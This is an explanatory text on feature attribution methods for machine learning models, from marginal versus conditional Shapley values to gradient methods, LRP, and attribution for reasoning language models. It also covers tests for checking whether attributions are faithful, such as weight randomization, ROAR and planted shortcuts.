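Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version. Because that version is hard to compute, they assumed independent features and approximated it with the marginal version. Two papers from 2019 argue that the conditional version is the wrong quantity to compute.

Sundararajan and Najmi object that the conditional version can give non-zero scores to features the model never uses. They trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients, and it used only three of the ten available features. The conditional version gave non-zero scores to the other seven as well. Someone checking whether a model ignores a protected characteristic could therefore wrongly conclude that the model uses it.

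They also show that a conditional score can move in the wrong direction. Suppose a model computes 100x + y, and the population consists of three equally common cases of (x, y): (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). With x at 1, raising y from 0 to 1 increases the output by 1, but the conditional score of y falls from 16.1 to −7.9. The score falls because one of the two cases with y at 1 has x at 0, which makes its output very low.

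Another problem is that sparse data can give every feature the same score. If nobody else in the data shares any of an applicant's exact values, any one feature identifies the applicant. Whichever feature comes first then gets the whole difference from the average, and each feature comes first equally often. Sundararajan and Najmi tried averaging over near matches instead, but the scores then varied with the definition of "near". They recommend a single baseline, as in the all-zero example. This baseline can share the applicant's age and other fixed characteristics, so that the explanation covers only what the applicant could change.

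Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for the marginal version on causal grounds. A model's inputs cause its output, whatever the causal relations among income, debt and housing in the outside world. Measuring an input's effect therefore means setting it to a value and letting the others vary as they usually do, as the marginal version does. On this view, estimating the conditional version more accurately makes SHAP worse.

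Janzing and colleagues also tested both versions on linear models, where they took a feature's true contribution to be its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average. The marginal scores were closer to this standard, but for a linear model the standard is the marginal Shapley value itself, so the test couldn't have favoured the conditional version. The causal argument is therefore stronger support for the marginal version than this experiment.

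The main argument against the marginal version is that it queries the model on inputs that never occur. Suppose again that the loan formula also adds 100 points for high income and subtracts 100 for owning a home, which changes no real applicant's score. The marginal values change to 72.5 for income, 12.5 for low debt and −50 for the house, while the conditional values stay the same. The new marginal values describe the altered formula correctly, but they depend on its scores for nonexistent applicants, namely high earners who rent and low earners who own. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2020 demonstration that a dishonest developer can exploit this by building a model that discriminates against real people but behaves fairly on Kernel SHAP's artificial inputs.

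Some auditors also want to credit features that the model does not use. A lender can discriminate through a proxy, such as neighbourhood, without using race. Conditional Shapley values can reveal this, because race would help to predict the score.

Kumar and colleagues consider neither version satisfactory, because the conditional scores also depend on which features are on the list. If the bank explains the loan score with income and debt alone, the conditional values are 22.5 for income and 12.5 for debt. Adding homeownership to the list raises the value of low debt to 13.3, although debt is unrelated to homeownership and the predictions have not changed. Two auditors who list different features could therefore report different scores for the same model.

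One proposed remedy is asymmetric Shapley values, which use only the orders in which causes come before their effects. If high income leads to homeownership, three of the six orders remain, and the values are 21.7 for income, 13.3 for low debt and 0 for homeownership. The result depends heavily on what the user already knows about the causes, which Kumar and colleagues consider a significant limitation.

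Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, reply that the right version depends on the purpose. They trained a model to predict loan defaults at LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. For each applicant, they ranked the features by each version of the Shapley value, then replaced up to ten of them, one by one, with the population average. The predicted risk fell much further with the marginal ranking. This was almost guaranteed, because in this kind of model the marginal value measures the effect of replacing a feature with its average.

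The other experiment used gene measurements from leukaemia patients. Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a model that tends to use only one gene from a correlated group. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes because it also gave credit to genes the model did not use. A biologist choosing genes for further study would want this ranking, even though it misdescribes which genes the model uses.

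Their distinction is enough to choose between the two versions in most practical cases. The marginal version is better for a customer whom the bank has refused, because the customer needs to know about the bank's formula. The conditional version is better for finding proxies. Computing both is also useful, because a large gap, such as 0 against 10.8 for the house, indicates that a feature's importance comes from its correlation with others. Neither version is enough on its own to decide how to act. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model that computes 2 − (x − 1)², where x has mean 0 and variance 1. Someone with x = 1 gets a Shapley value of +2, but raising x would lower the output.

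Researchers disagree about which version is standard. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) describes the marginal version as dominant, and *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) calls it the most common. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) instead calls the conditional version standard.

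SHAP values can also depend on the software version. TreeSHAP offers both its original method and a marginal one, and recent releases use the marginal one by default, according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026). Kumar and colleagues class the original method as conditional, but it gives no credit to features the trees don't use, so in the loan example it would assign the house a value of 0. According to the same 2026 paper, shapr and xplainfi, two packages for conditional importance, provide no confidence intervals with established guarantees. A report of SHAP values is therefore incomplete without the value function, the reference population and the software version.

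### Irrelevant features with high scores

Marques-Silva and Huang make a more basic objection in *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), which applies even when the features are independent and the marginal and conditional versions agree. They compare Shapley values with a definition of relevance from logic. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their current values guarantees the model's output, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature would make it insufficient. A feature is relevant to an output if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

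One of their classifiers has four features, each 0 or 1. It outputs 1 if feature 1 is 0 and exactly one of the other three features is 1, and 0 otherwise. When all four features are 0, the output is 0. Changing feature 1 alone leaves the output at 0, but changing any one of features 2, 3 and 4 alone changes it to 1. For this input, the only minimal sufficient set is therefore {2, 3, 4}, and feature 1 is irrelevant.

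To compute the Shapley values, Marques-Silva and Huang treat all 16 possible inputs as equally likely. Three of them give an output of 1, so the average output is 3/16. The table shows what happens when feature 1 joins a group and takes the value 0.

| How many of features 2, 3 and 4 are known | Average output before | Average output after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3/16 | 3/8 | 3/16 |
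| One | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Two | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each row has a quarter of the total weight, so the Shapley value of feature 1 is 0.172. By the same method, features 2, 3 and 4 each get −0.120. Feature 1 therefore has the largest score in absolute terms, although it is the only irrelevant feature.

Marques-Silva and Huang then checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features. In 61.7% of them, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one of the 16 possible inputs. This figure makes the problem look more common than it is, because one such input is enough to count the whole function. By their totals, such a ranking occurred for about 10% of all function-and-input pairs, and an irrelevant feature ranked first, as in the example, for only about 0.16%. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) extends the proof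 to functions with any number of yes-or-no features.

A revised version of the argument in *Communications of the ACM*, also titled *Explainability is Not a Game*, gives a more striking example, in which a college predicts how many extracurricular activities a student will take up. The prediction is 1 for every honours student. For other students who study arts, it is 4 or 7, depending on whether they come from a rural or an urban home. For everyone else, it is 0. If an honours student comes from an urban home and studies science, only honours status matters to the prediction. Yet honours status gets a Shapley value of 0, while the urban home gets 0.08 and science gets −0.5.

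Honours status has a value of zero because the rises and falls it causes cancel exactly over all the orders in which the features can be learned. Learning first that the student has honours lowers the expected number from the average prediction of 1.42 to 1. If the subject is already known to be science, learning about honours raises the expected number from 0.5 to 1. If the two predictions for arts students change from 4 and 7 to 2 and 3, the value of honours status becomes 0.28, the largest of the three, although the predictions for honours students stay the same.

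### Replies and repairs

The best reply to this critique is that Shapley values and logical relevance measure different things. Kumar and colleagues describe a set of Shapley values as an explanation of why the model gave this output instead of its average output. In the four-feature example, learning only that feature 1 is 0 doubles the expected output, so its positive score is a correct part of that explanation.

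In the loan model, high debt alone guarantees a refusal, so income is irrelevant in the logical sense for an applicant with high income and high debt. With approval as 1 and refusal as 0, the marginal Shapley values are still +0.125 for income and −0.375 for debt. A bank could reasonably tell this customer that a high income helped but wasn't enough, but it would be wrong to say that income affected the final decision.

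The sign of a score does not reliably distinguish irrelevant features from relevant ones. It does in the four-feature example, where the irrelevant feature has a positive score and the relevant ones have negative scores. But in 11.65% of the functions Marques-Silva and Huang checked, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one with the same sign for at least one input. Using a single baseline does not solve the problem either. If the baseline sets features 1 and 2 to 1 and the others to 0, feature 1 gets +0.5 and feature 2 gets −0.5.

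The critique therefore rules out reading a high score as proof that a feature determined the output, or a score of 0 as proof that it had no role, but it doesn't show that Shapley values are useless. *Explainability is Not a Game* also reports experiments on larger classifiers in which the scores from SHAP software had almost no correlation with the exact Shapley values. This may be the more serious problem for users of estimated scores.

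*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), an earlier paper by the same two researchers, proposes a different importance measure that respects relevance, though they concede its connection to Shapley values is unclear. Another fix keeps the Shapley formula but changes the value function.

One option is to define *v(S)* as the share of inputs matching the known features that get the same output as the applicant. This removes the size of the predicted numbers from the calculation. In the college example, honours status gets 0.5 and the other features get 0. This definition doesn't help with the four-feature classifier, where it only reverses the sign of every score.

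A stricter option sets *v(S)* to 1 if the known features guarantee the output and to 0 if they don't. An irrelevant feature then always gets 0, because adding it to a group never creates a guarantee. Features 2, 3 and 4 of the four-feature classifier get 1/3 each, and honours status gets 1. However, someone has to prove each guarantee, which is practical only for some kinds of model, and Marques-Silva and Huang acknowledge the computational complexity of logic-based explanation. The scores also lose the original units, so a bank could no longer use them to say how many points a feature was worth.

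The stricter option still requires a decision about which inputs count. In the case of an approved loan applicant, every homeowner who exists has a high income, so low debt and a house together guarantee approval among real people. If only real people count, low debt gets 2/3, while income and the house get 1/6 each. If hypothetical high earners who rent and low earners who own also count, income and low debt get 1/2 each and the house gets 0.

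## Scoring features with gradients

Gradient methods are faster than perturbation because one forward pass and one backward pass through a neural network give the gradient for every input feature, even for a picture with 50,000 pixels. The forward pass runs the network from input to output, and the backward pass works from the output back to the input, layer by layer.

To take gradients of the loan score, we let high income (*x*) and low debt (*y*) take any value between 0 and 1. The score is then 20 + 30x + 10y + 20xy.

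### Gradients at a single point

The simplest method uses the gradients themselves as scores. For images, the scores form a saliency map, which usually colours each pixel by its largest absolute gradient across the colour channels. For the applicant with high income, low debt and a house, the gradient is 30 + 20y = 50 for income, 10 + 20x = 30 for debt and 0 for the house.

Gradient times input multiplies each gradient by the feature's value. This applicant's values are all 1, so the scores are still 50 and 30. For an applicant with high income and high debt, both gradients are 30, but gradient times input gives 30 for income and 0 for debt. The gradient shows that lowering this person's debt would help, while the product is nonzero only for advantages the person already has.

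The first applicant's scores of 50 and 30 count the bonus twice, as with occlusion, so they add up to 80 even though raising both features from 0 adds only 60 points.

Gradients can also miss an effect completely, a problem called saturation. Suppose a model's output is the smaller of *x* and 1. As *x* rises from 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At *x* = 2 the gradient is 0, so both methods give *x* a score of 0 even though *x* produced the whole output.

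Saliency maps also often look speckled, because the gradient can vary sharply between similar inputs. SmoothGrad makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each and averages their saliency maps, as Zhang and colleagues describe. The averaging helps little with saturation. If the noise at x = 2 has a standard deviation of 0.5, only about 2% of the copies fall below 1, where the gradient is 1, so the average gradient is about 0.02. A smoother map is not necessarily more faithful, which is one reason to test maps by randomizing the network's parameters.

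### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed averaging the gradients along a straight line from a baseline to the input. For an input *x* and a baseline *x′*, the score of feature *i* is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

Here *F* is the model and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the saturation example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the whole rise in the output.

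For the loan score, the line from zero passes through points where income and debt both equal α. The income gradient there is 30 + 20α, which averages 40, and the debt gradient is 10 + 20α, which averages 20. These averages are the two features' scores, and they add up to the 60-point change.

The scores add up to the total change in output because of the fundamental theorem of calculus. At each small step along the line, the output changes by the sum of each feature's gradient times its movement, and adding up all the steps gives the total change. Gradient times input instead applies the final gradients to the whole distance, which is correct only if the gradients stay constant along the way.

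Software approximates the integral by adding up gradients at a finite number of points. With 20 equal steps and the gradient measured at the far end of each, the loan scores are 40.5 and 20.5, a total of 61. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5% of the correct value, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend comparing the total with the actual change in output and adding steps if the two differ too much.

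The method helped the researchers find a flaw in the architecture of a chemistry network. They noticed that several atoms in one molecule had identical scores although they were bonded to different atoms. The researchers also used the scores to find that the name "charles" triggered a yes/no prediction in a network that classified questions by the type of answer needed.

### Choosing the baseline and the path

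Sundararajan and colleagues used a black image as the baseline for pictures. The formula multiplies each average gradient by the difference between the pixel and its baseline, so a black pixel always gets a score of 0. In a photograph of a black beetle on white sand, the beetle's black pixels therefore get no credit, even if the classifier relies on them. With a white baseline, the sand's white pixels get a score of 0 instead.

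Sarpong and Commey list alternatives that include a blurred copy of the picture and an average over many baselines from the training data. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues set the numbers that represent each word to zero. No real text corresponds to this baseline, but they argue that it works because training tends to give unimportant words small numbers.

A good baseline should also produce an output near zero, so that the attributions account for nearly all of the output for the input being explained. But a near-zero output isn't enough to make a baseline good. Someone could alter a picture of a microscope very slightly so that its score for "elephant" is zero, but with that picture as the baseline, the attributions for an elephant picture would partly reflect the microscope.

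The loan scores also depend on the baseline. If the baseline is an average applicant, with 0.5 for every feature, income gets 22.5 and debt gets 12.5. These scores equal the marginal Shapley values from the previous section. The scores with the zero baseline also matched their Shapley counterparts.

The two methods can disagree. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of two features, and the first feature goes from 0 to 1 while the second goes from 0 to 3. Integrated gradients gives the first feature the entire change of 1, because that feature is the smaller one all along the straight line from start to end. Shapley values give each feature 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring one answer to the other is "somewhat subjective".

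The path can change the scores too. A path that raises one loan feature fully before the other gives the same scores as adding the features in that order did in the Shapley calculation. All of these paths produce the right total, but the straight line also treats interchangeable features equally. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that other researchers found counterexamples to the original claims that integrated gradients is unique. They prove that, for each of four sets of properties, it is the only method within a class of methods that use a baseline to satisfy the whole set. This supports using the straight line if those properties matter to the user, but it doesn't help with choosing a baseline.

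### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM works on convolutional networks, which detect patterns in pictures. Each convolutional layer produces a set of feature maps, which are grids showing where the layer has detected particular patterns. Grad-CAM asks which maps in one layer matter to a class, such as "dog", and combines them into a heat map:

αₖ = average over all positions of ∂(class score) / ∂Aₖ

heat map = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aₖ)

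Here *Aₖ* is feature map *k*. Suppose a layer has two maps with two positions each. The first map contains 3 and 0, and the second contains 1 and 2. If their average gradients are 2 and −1, the weighted sum is 5 at the left position and −2 at the right. Grad-CAM replaces the negative number with 0, so it highlights only the left position.

The heat map is coarse because it has the same resolution as the layer. If the layer's grid is 7 × 7 and the picture is 224 pixels wide, each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels. Grad-CAM may also highlight only one of several similar objects. Its scores show roughly where the evidence for a class is, and they don't add up to the class score.

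### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides a model's output among the units of the layer below, then repeats the division until it reaches the input. Each unit's share is called its relevance. The rules for dividing it are designed to keep the total relevance the same at every layer.

*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, a 2025 paper of that title, describes LRP as a set of rules, one for each type of layer. For a layer that computes weighted sums, a common rule is

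Rᵢ = Σⱼ [ zᵢⱼ / (Σₖ zₖⱼ + ε · sign(Σₖ zₖⱼ)) ] · Rⱼ

where *zᵢⱼ* is what unit *i* contributes to unit *j*, *Rⱼ* is the relevance of unit *j*, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. If two units contribute 6 and 2 to a unit with a relevance of 4, they get 3 and 1. An activation function, which transforms one number at a time, passes its relevance back unchanged.

Multiplication needs a different rule. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that splitting the relevance equally between two factors can make the scores depend on how the network does its arithmetic. If a network computes 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 by multiplying 2 by 3 first, the three numbers get relevance scores of 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, they get 12, 6 and 6. Integrated gradients from zero gives each number 8 in both cases, because it depends only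 on the function the network computes.

LRP is much faster than integrated gradients, since it needs only one backward pass.

| Method | Passes for one output | What the scores add up to |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1 forward, 1 backward | Nothing in particular |
| Gradient times input | 1 forward, 1 backward | Usually nothing in particular |
| SmoothGrad | 1 forward and 1 backward per noisy copy | Nothing in particular |
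| Integrated gradients | 1 forward and 1 backward per step | The change in output from the baseline |
| Grad-CAM | 1 forward, 1 backward to the chosen layer | Nothing in particular |
| LRP | 1 forward, 1 backward with altered rules | The output, apart from any share assigned to constants |

### Scoring the words a language model reads

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a list of numbers called an embedding. Gradient methods score every number in the embedding and add these scores to get the token's score. The output to explain is often the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a particular next token. For a whole response, it is the sum of the logarithms for all the response's tokens. If the token scores add up to the change in this output, the score of a sentence or passage is the sum of its tokens'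 scores.

Most language models are transformers, which use attention to combine information from different tokens. For each token, an attention layer computes a weighted sum of value vectors from the tokens it can attend to. The attention weights are convenient as explanations because the model has already computed them, but they leave out the contents of the value vectors and everything the other layers do.

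Researchers have adapted LRP to attention in two main ways. CP-LRP treats the attention weights as constants and sends all the relevance through the values. AttnLRP divides the relevance equally between the weights and the values and then traces the weights' share further back. A study by You and colleagues compared both methods, and integrated gradients, with the effect of masking one token at a time in BERT, an older language model, which they had trained to classify film reviews. On short reviews, the average correlation with masking was 0.52 for CP-LRP, 0.22 for AttnLRP and −0.05 for integrated gradients. On longer reviews, it was 0.26 for CP-LRP, 0.25 for AttnLRP and 0 for integrated gradients.

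These correlations don't establish which method is best, because masking one token at a time misses the effects of combinations. When You and colleagues instead removed the highest-scoring tokens cumulatively from the short reviews, AttnLRP did better than CP-LRP. But the correlations do show that integrated gradients can fail to identify the tokens whose removal matters, even though its scores add up to the right total.

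Context attribution scores the documents or sentences in a model's context when it answered. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) suggests treating the highest-scoring sources as citations, which a reader can use to check the answer. The reader still has to judge whether a source supports the answer, because a high score means only that the answer depended on that source.

*ContextCite* (2024), an earlier paper on the same task, compares several simple ways to score sources, including average attention and the similarity between the embeddings of the source and the answer. Similarity is a poor substitute for attribution because a passage can closely resemble the answer even if the model would have given the same answer without it.

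### Long reasoning before the answer

Many recent models write hundreds or thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. This makes attribution slower, because most methods explain one output token at a time. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* that integrated gradients can take more than ten hours for a 5,000-token response.

The reasoning also reduces the share of attribution that goes to the prompt. Pan and colleagues used AttnLRP to explain answers from Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on a task that required finding several facts in a long text. As the reasoning grew longer, its share of the attribution rose from about 80% to more than 90%. When the model answered directly, the highest-scoring tenth of the prompt tokens included 26% of those that mattered. With reasoning, this fell below 10%, even though the ranking covered only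 prompt tokens.

For example, suppose an answer gets 80% of its credit from a reasoning step and 20% directly from fact B in the prompt. The reasoning step gets 90% of its own credit from fact A and 10% from fact B. Counting only direct influence gives A nothing and B 20%. Following the credit back through the reasoning gives A 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% and B 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 28%, which reverses the ranking.

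Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, present CAGE, a method that applies this calculation to every path from the prompt to the answer. They tested it on maths problems with irrelevant sentences mixed in, and measured coverage, meaning how many of the necessary sentences got a reasonable share of the credit. CAGE did better than direct attribution in 17 of 20 comparisons, with an average improvement of 40%. Most of the gain came when perturbation supplied the underlying scores. With integrated gradients, coverage on the two 8-billion-parameter models fell slightly, from 0.160 to 0.151 and from 0.582 to 0.580. CAGE also sets negative scores to zero, so it can't show which sentences made the answer less likely.

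Pan and colleagues propose FlashTrace, which scores a whole span of output tokens in one pass, then uses the scores of the reasoning tokens as weights in another pass that traces them further back. They report a speedup of more than 130 times over existing methods.

*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also addresses saturation. The method runs the model on the original prompt and on a copy with the chosen tokens masked, keeping the response fixed. It uses a single backward pass in which each gradient is replaced with the average slope between the two runs. For the function that returns the smaller of *x* and 1, the average slope between *x* = 0 and *x* = 2 is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the correct score of 1. The token scores can be positive or negative, and they add up to the change in the response's log-probability.

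Using Qwen3-8B, Liang and colleagues measured how much of the known evidence each method ranked near the top. The first two columns below cover questions about two or eight items hidden in a long text. Variable tracking requires following a chain of assignments, and HotpotQA requires combining facts from several passages.

| Method | Two items | Eight items | Variable tracking | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
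| Perturbation | 39.1% | 1.0% | 30.0% | 35.4% |
| AttnLRP | 21.5% | 7.6% | 79.0% | 87.5% |
| FlashTrace | 46.3% | 7.7% | 76.6% | 75.0% |
| DeltaTrace | 67.2% | 13.6% | 87.8% | 85.4% |

The HotpotQA column gives the share of questions for which a method found every supporting fact. There were only 48 questions, and AttnLRP beat DeltaTrace by one. The eight-item task is harder partly because the methods could still select only 10% of the tokens. Even DeltaTrace missed most of the evidence in that task.

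DeltaTrace also had the best results on 10 of 13 tasks in a test that masks the highest-scoring tokens first and measures how quickly the response becomes less likely. This test favours DeltaTrace somewhat, because it replaces tokens with the same end-of-text marker that DeltaTrace uses as its baseline. DeltaTrace splits products equally, as AttnLRP does, so 2 × 3 × 4 with a baseline of zero again gives either 6, 6 and 12 or 12, 6 and 6, depending on the order of multiplication.

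A further problem for models that reason about pictures is that image and text scores may not be comparable. In an example from Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Tracing the Evidence*, the important part of a picture is an officer's cap. Direct attribution ranked the cap 164th of 176 image patches. Following the strongest path through the reasoning raised it to 51st, and adding up all the paths raised it to 2nd. Their method, VTRACE, also rescales the image and text scores according to how much the response's probability falls when the image or the text is masked. On MMStar, a set of visual questions, VTRACE scored 0.180 on a masking test where lower is better, compared with 0.204 for FlashTrace and 0.219 for AttnLRP.

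The meaning of a token score depends on which part of the response it explains. For example, a language model might read a loan application, write a page of reasoning and refuse the loan. If the score explains only the word "refuse", with the reasoning held fixed, the debt figure in the application may get little credit because the reasoning already states that the debt is too high. If the score explains the whole response, the debt figure gets credit, but the applicant's name may too because the model repeats it, so a high score for the name would not show that it affected the decision.

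Neither score shows what the model would have written without the debt figure, because both keep the original response. Finding out requires removing the figure and letting the model write new responses, preferably several, because the wording can vary from run to run. An early change could have a large effect on the rest of the reasoning. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) found that a few sentences, typically ones where the model plans or backtracks, disproportionately influence what follows.

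## Checking a feature attribution

Nobody can check a network's attribution directly, because nobody knows which features the network relied on. Most tests therefore change the random seed, the network's weights, the input or the training data, and compare the result with what a faithful method should give.

The simplest test, already suggested for LIME, is to rerun the method with different random seeds and compare the rankings and signs. Consistent results are not evidence that the attributions are faithful to the model, because a method that gave every feature the same score on every run would also pass.

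### Randomizing the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a test of whether a method depends on the trained model at all:

1. Compute the attribution for an input with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and compute the attribution again.
3. Continue layer by layer towards the input until the whole network is random.
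4. Measure how similar each new attribution is to the original.

An attribution that barely changes when the network's parameters are replaced cannot reflect what the network learned. In the loan formula, replacing the parameters 30, 10 and 20 with 5, 25 and −10 changes the gradients for an applicant with high income and low debt from 50 and 30 to −5 and 15. A method that gave one point to each of the applicant's advantages would fail this check because it would produce the same list before and after the replacement.

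Adebayo and colleagues ran the test on Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet photographs, and on smaller networks for pictures of digits and clothes. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the backward pass, failed, as did its combination with Grad-CAM. Their maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no model.

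The results for integrated gradients and gradient times input depended on how the researchers compared the maps. After they randomized several blocks of layers, the outline of a bird was still visible and the ranking by absolute score was still similar. But the rank correlation between signed scores fell to zero almost immediately. The outline survives because both methods multiply by the input, so a black background gets a score of 0 whatever the weights are. Keeping the signs makes sense when running this test.

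A companion test trains a network on shuffled labels until it has memorized more than 95% of them, then compares its attributions with those of a normally trained network. Guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a digit for the network trained on shuffled labels, and an analyst could easily have mistaken the map for a sensible explanation.

Later work questioned whether a failure always counts against the method. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) point out that a digit is the only thing in its picture. Even a random network may therefore respond mainly to the digit, and a correct map of that network would then highlight it. They trained a network to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. On this task, guided backpropagation gave clearly different maps for the trained and random networks.

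Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did worse than gradient methods in tests that randomized the network's weights, but better in tests that blurred the highest-scoring parts of 1,000 ImageNet pictures. They give two reasons for the conflict. First, randomization tests reward maps that change, and two maps of random noise have nothing in common, so a useless method can get an excellent score. Second, a partly randomized network keeps some of its old behaviour, so a faithful explanation should also stay similar. ResNet-34, for example, has connections that carry signals around a layer unchanged, and after the researchers randomized one layer, the network's scores for 1,000 classes still correlated strongly with the originals.

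Several of these researchers had helped to develop LRP, which does poorly on the test, but the argument about noise holds for any method. They accept that explanations should respond to the weights, but recommend using the test only to rule out methods that ignore the model, not to rank the methods that pass.

### Deleting features, with and without retraining

A deletion test replaces the highest-scoring feature with a neutral value, then the next highest, and records the model's output after each step. The faster the output falls, the better the ranking. An insertion test starts from a neutral input and adds features in the same order, so a good ranking makes the output rise quickly. For the loan applicant who scores 80, deleting income, then debt, then the house gives scores of 30, 20 and 20. The reverse order gives 80, 50 and 20.

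Both tests take little compute and use the model under study, but they feed it inputs unlike anything in its training data. The output may fall because a feature mattered or because the input looks strange. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed that the second effect can be large. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures, the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard image network, fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on pictures altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the information was still there.

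Their alternative is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

1. Score the pixels of every training and test picture with the attribution method.
2. Replace the top-scoring 10% of each picture with the average colour, and make further copies with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% replaced.
3. Train new networks from scratch on each altered training set.
4. Measure their accuracy on the matching test set, and compare it with the accuracy after random removal. A better ranking gives a lower accuracy.

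Hooker and colleagues applied ROAR to three image collections and trained five networks for each setting. Removing the pixels chosen by plain gradients, integrated gradients or guided backpropagation lowered accuracy less than removing random pixels did. SmoothGrad was no better. Two of its variants lowered accuracy far more than random removal did: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the noisy scores before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance.

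However, ROAR measures information in the data, and the retrained network may use different features from the original one. Homeownership matches income exactly in the bank's data, so if the bank deletes income and retrains, the new model can use homeownership and lose no accuracy. ROAR would then give no credit to a correct attribution to income. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every redundant copy is removed, which is one reason to test several levels of removal.

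The shape of the removed area matters too. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) removed half of each bird photograph in a standard collection without using an attribution method to choose the pixels. After retraining, accuracy was 71% when the removed pixels were scattered and 28% when they formed a single rectangle. Neighbouring pixels carry similar information, so a network can fill in scattered gaps much more easily than a large hole.

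This gives blurry maps an advantage. Song and colleagues blurred attribution maps with a filter that had no access to the picture or the model, so it couldn't have added information about either. Blurring still improved the average result in 76 of 81 comparisons with ROAR and 78 of 81 with ROAD, a later variant designed to stop the shape of the removed area from giving away the label. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already found that smoothing its own maps brought their ROAR results level with Grad-CAM's.

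This effect may explain part of the lead of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that both tended to remove whole objects. Song and colleagues recommend reporting how blurry the maps are alongside the ROAR result, rather than abandoning ROAR. Blurring a method's maps and rerunning the test is a simple way to see how much the shape contributes.

### Planting a shortcut

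A more direct approach is to build a model whose reliance on a particular feature is known. The bank could do this with a branch code that has nothing to do with creditworthiness:

1. Set the code to 1 for approved applicants in the training data and 0 for the rest.
2. Train a model, then change only the code for some new applicants to confirm that the output depends on it.
3. Check whether the attribution method gives the code a high score.
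4. Train a second model on data with the codes shuffled, and check that the code's score falls to about 0.

Step 2 is needed because a model may ignore the shortcut if income and debt already predict the label. Step 4 identifies methods that highlight anything conspicuous.

Yona and Greenfeld used tasks of this kind to get pictures with known answers. In one task, each picture combined a photograph from a group of classes that included espresso and bananas with one from a group that included baboons and payphones. Only the first photograph determined the label. After training, plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted that photograph, while their maps for an untrained network covered both photographs. In another task, two networks were given the same pictures of digits with added shapes. One had learned to name the digit and the other the shape, and the maps highlighted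 the object that each network had learned to name.

Guided backpropagation can therefore fail the weight test on ordinary pictures and still find the right object here. The evidence is a set of example maps in which the objects were large and separate. A method that finds an espresso cup could still miss a faint pattern spread over many pixels, so a planted shortcut should resemble the fault the user is worried about. Even if the method finds the shortcut, a person might not notice the fault from the map.

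### When methods disagree

Users often try several methods on the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often seen methods disagree. Twenty-four thought the numbers from different methods were not comparable, so they looked at the top features, their order and their signs.

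The researchers turned these answers into six measures of agreement. Four of them compare the top *k* features in two explanations:

- **Feature agreement:** the share of features that appear in both lists.
- **Rank agreement:** the share that appear in both lists at the same rank.
- **Sign agreement:** the share that appear in both lists with the same sign.
- **Signed rank agreement:** the share with both the same rank and the same sign.

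The other two measures, rank correlation and pairwise rank agreement, apply to any set of features the user selects. Rank correlation compares the two rankings as a whole, and pairwise rank agreement gives the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order. If one method ranks income first and debt second, and another ranks debt first and income second, feature agreement for the top two is 1 but rank agreement is 0. Reporting only one measure can therefore make two methods look much closer than they are.

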